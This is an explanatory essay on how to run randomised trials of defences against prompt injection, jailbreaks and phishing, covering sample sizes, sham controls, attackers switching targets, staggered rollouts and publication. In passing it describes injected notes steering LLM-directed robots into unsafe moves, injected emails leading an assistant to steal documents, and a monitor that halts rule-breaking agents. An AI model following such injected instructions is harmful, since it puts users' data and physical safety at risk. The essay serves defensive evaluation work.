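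The paper also gives two incompatible sets of group sizes. Its description of the method lists 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate it reports, 14.1%, fits only the second set. Assigning people with equal chances would almost never put 183 of 303 in one group. If the researchers recruited some groups at different times, the groups may have differed in more than the warning, so the ranking needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

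Trials of defences should include a sham condition, as a small experiment with simulated robots did. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) had language models direct two robots in a shared packing task. Singh gave the models a note with false information in the attack runs, a harmless note of the same length and format in the sham runs, and no note in the clean runs. The robots received orders to move too close together in 2 of 24 attack runs, 2 of 23 sham runs and 1 of 25 clean runs.

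A sham group shows whether the content of the note matters or whether any extra text disturbs the robots. In a trial of approval requests, the sham requests could appear just as often as the real ones but at random moments. If they prevented as many thefts, the benefit would come from interrupting people rather than from detecting attacks. Phishing training may work this way. Ho and colleagues cite a later study by Lain's group in which trained employees did no better than colleagues who only received emails warning them about the consequences of clicking again.

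Singh registered four predictions in advance, and two failed. One was that the lower confidence limit for the attack runs would exceed the clean rate, but the limit was 1% and the clean rate was 4%. The other concerned whether a classifier could tell attack runs from sham runs only by features of the note. The experiment was much too small to test the first prediction, even before a software failure eliminated 24 of its 96 runs. With so few events, the similar counts don't show that the attack was harmless either.

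The same paper does use simulated agents to test a defence, a monitor that permanently stops an agent once it has broken more rules than expected. With the monitor, an attacker who could see its rule and current score caused 3.81 violations per deployment instead of 12.00, a fall of 68%. But the agents carried out an average of only 12.21 tasks instead of 24, so violations per task fell by much less, from 50% to 31%. If a trial counted only successful attacks, any defence that stopped the product from working would look effective.

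### How many users a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually want at least 80%, and accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none. If p₁ is the share of units that attackers compromise without the defence and p₂ the share with it, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

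units, which may be users, accounts or organisations. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a defence that halves a compromise rate of 8%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 per group. Singh's attack and clean rates were close to 8% and 4%, with about 25 runs in each group.

| Compromised without the defence | With the defence | Units per group, 5% threshold | Units per group, 0.5% threshold |
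|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 550 | 930 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 7,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 800,000 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. The guidelines cover trials that give people access to AI and measure how those people perform, but the same reasoning applies to trials of defences. The stricter threshold makes a trial about 70% larger. That seems justified when other companies will rely on the result, and less so for a cheap safeguard that a company can easily remove.

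At the 5% threshold, every trial in the table needs between 65 and 70 compromises in total. The number of users matters mainly because it determines how many compromises occur. A trial can therefore enrol fewer users if it chooses the people attackers target most. If finance staff face a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, about 47,000 per group would be enough, although the result might not hold for everybody else.

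Researchers could also count an earlier step, such as the assistant trying to follow an injected instruction, whether or not a later check stopped it. Or they could send harmless attacks of their own, as the hospital did. This gives them as many events as they want, but because they choose the attacks, the results have much of the same uncertainty as a laboratory test.

Imperfect monitoring makes trials larger still. If the monitor misses half of all compromises in both groups, it records rates of 8% and 4% as 4% and 2%, and the trial needs 1,140 units per group instead of 550. False alarms are far worse when real events are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the defence halves it, and the monitor wrongly reports a compromise for one user in 1,000. The trial would need 6.7 million users per group. Having people check each reported compromise, without knowing which group it came from,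 is much easier than running a trial that large.

Both groups also need the same monitor, because a defence that keeps its own logs could otherwise make the protected group report more incidents.

### What a clean result is worth

A small trial of a good defence may end with no compromises in the protected group. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. After 1,000 deployments with no compromise, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 deployments with no detected compromise, or 60,000 if the monitor detects only half of compromises.

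The rule does not show whether the defence helped. If nobody attacked, the unprotected group will probably have no recorded incidents either.

Kaur asks how far such a result should change somebody's mind. Take two possibilities: a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, or at half that rate. After n prompts with no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

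AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a reader thinks a system's failure rate per prompt is equally likely to be p or half of p. If p is 1%, a run with no failures should lower the reader's belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, that belief falls only to 44%, and if p is 1 in 100,000 it hardly changes. A benchmark of this size therefore gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

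Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A somewhat larger benchmark would not help much, so developers need another kind of evidence for the worst and rarest harms.

A skilled red team's failure to break a system is strong evidence that the system is acceptable only if the team would be much more likely to fail against an acceptable system than against an unsafe one. If a campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would break even the acceptable system 85% of the time, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. The success rate on unsafe systems is 90% in both cases,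 so readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from that rate alone. To estimate both rates, the red team would also have to attack a system known to be unsafe and one known to be acceptable. Testing a known unsafe system is feasible, but testing a known acceptable one is harder because somebody has to establish that it is acceptable without relying on the same attacks.

Kaur's figures for these campaigns are invented. The calculation treats each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Thousands of queries from a few persistent attackers therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent queries would. The same problem affects Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

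### Attackers who switch targets

In a randomised trial of a defence, attackers may respond by switching from protected customers to unprotected ones. Statisticians call this interference between the groups. Medical trials can usually assume it is absent, because treating one patient doesn't make another ill. Suppose thieves send 10,000 malicious emails to the assistant's customers and 1% work, causing 100 thefts. The company then gives half its customers a defence that blocks every attempt. If the thieves notice and send all 10,000 emails to the other half, there are still 100 thefts. The trial would record none in the protected group and 100 in the unprotected group, so the defence would look perfect even though it had not reduced the total.

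The bias can also make the defence look less useful than it is. If the company catches a thief through a protected account and bans the sender everywhere, the unprotected customers benefit too.

A trial can vary the share of users it protects to test whether a defence diverts attacks to unprotected users or helps them too. The company could protect 20% of users in some randomly chosen regions and 80% in others, then compare only the unprotected users. If those in the 80% regions receive more attacks, thieves are probably switching to them. If they suffer fewer thefts, the defence may be helping people who don't have it. The company has to log attempts as well as thefts to make both comparisons.

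Jailbreak defences are harder to randomise than defences against prompt injection, because the user is the attacker. Somebody who wants help with a weapon could open accounts until one lacked the safeguard, so the trial itself would create a way round the defence. With prompt injection, the account usually belongs to the victim, and the attacker often can't see which group the victim is in.

How quickly attackers respond probably depends on what they can see. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes controlled experiments against services that automate social-network accounts. The services reacted differently to being openly blocked than to having their artificial activity quietly removed later. A blocked operator learns at once that something has to change, but removal days later gives a much vaguer signal. This is the closest published example the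 search found of an experiment with defences against real, uninvited attackers, though it concerns spam-like abuse, not attacks on a model.

Even a trial with no switching may overstate how well a defence works. While half the customers remain unprotected, thieves have little reason to work out how to beat the defence. They may start only after the company has given it to everyone, when no comparison group is left. The company could keep a small unprotected group for several more months, report the effect week by week, and pay an adaptive red team to attack the defence. If the red team soon gets through, a good result in the first month is weak evidence that the defence will keep working.

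### Randomising organisations and staggering the release

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation based on how people in a trial affect each other. For the email assistant, the natural unit is the organisation. Colleagues forward messages and warn each other about scams, so protecting one person partly protects others in the same office. Randomising whole organisations keeps most of these effects within a group.

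It also makes the trial much larger, because people in the same organisation tend to face the same attackers and are less informative than the same number of strangers. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar prompts, multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per organisation and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 100 people per organisation and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. The 550 people per group become about 3,300, in 33 organisations. Enrolling 1,000 people at each organisation would reduce that only to 28 organisations, so it is better to recruit more organisations than more people at each.

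In a staggered rollout, all the organisations eventually get the defence, in random order. Suppose there are 40 organisations and ten get the defence at the start of each month. Researchers compare ten protected organisations with 30 unprotected ones in the first month, 20 with 20 in the second, and 30 with ten in the third. The comparison ends at the start of the fourth month, when the last ten get the defence.

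Researchers must compare organisations within the same month. Later months contain more protected organisations, so if attacks happened to decline over the period, comparing all protected months with all unprotected ones would make the defence appear to have caused the decline. The design also depends on lucky timing, since researchers would learn nothing from a wave of attacks in month four. But it would be easy to adopt for a company that already releases new features to a few customers at a time. The company would only have to choose the order at random and record it.

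The guidelines also recommend fixing the version of the model under test. This is sensible for the assistant, which should be the same in both groups, but freezing the defence would be unrealistic when the seller normally updates it every week. The trial could test the defence with its usual updates and record the date of each one.

### Withholding a defence, and recruiting attackers

Leaving people unprotected is hard to justify if there is already good evidence that a defence works, but often there isn't. Companies charge for phishing training and regulators recommend it, yet its measured benefit was 1.7 points. Where the benefit is uncertain, a staggered rollout delays protection by a few months at most. A trial can also give everyone the current defence and add the new one for half of them. Shadow deployment leaves users' existing protection in place, but it can't show how attackers respond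 to being blocked.

The hospital's trial was easier to justify ethically than most. The fake emails harmed nobody directly, the hospital was already sending them, and it assured employees that clicking would not affect their jobs. The university's review board judged that the outside researchers' work was not human-subjects research, because the data already existed and were anonymous. A trial that left customers open to real thieves would also need somebody independent to watch the results and a rule, agreed in advance, for ending the trial if the unprotected group suffers badly.

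Another solution is to recruit attackers who agree to take part, randomise them, and have them attack test accounts instead of real victims. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) had more than 130 professional red teamers attack a computer network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether the attackers were told about deception, which gave four conditions. According to *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, a later analysis of the data, decoys affected the attackers' behaviour most when the attackers knew deception was present.

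This finding is useful for planning trials of AI defences, because a company has to decide whether to announce the defence. A secret A/B test measures the effect of an unannounced defence, and announcing it could make that effect larger or smaller. Attackers who know about a jailbreak classifier may give up sooner, or may look for its weak points.

A similar trial could randomly assign volunteers to an email assistant with or without a new defence, give everyone the same goals and time, and record who reaches each goal. It would need far fewer people than a trial with customers, since skilled volunteers succeed much more often than 1 time in 10,000. With 60 volunteers in each group, it would have about 80% power to detect a fall from 50% to 25% in the share who steal a document. But volunteers don't decide whether to attack, so the result would cover the chance of success but not the number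 of attempts.

### Getting the results published

Companies have little reason to publish a trial in which an expensive defence did nothing, or one that reveals how often attackers succeed. The figures they do release are often incomplete. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. It came from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem prompts out of 328. The model gave five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

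The hospital's arrangement was a workable compromise. Hospital staff ran the trial, and outside researchers analysed anonymous data and published the results, including unflattering ones. The researchers released their analysis code but not the data, and the hospital's contract with the training company Proofpoint prevented them from showing Proofpoint's phishing emails or lessons. Without the data, outsiders can't check the calculations, but they can repeat the design elsewhere.

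An AI company could show whether a defence reduced successful attacks without revealing how many there were. It could register the trial with an outside body before it starts, stating the defence, the outcome to be measured and the planned size, and later release the ratio of the attack success rates in the two groups with its confidence interval. Registration matters most for trials in which the defence fails, because otherwise nobody outside the company would know they had taken place.
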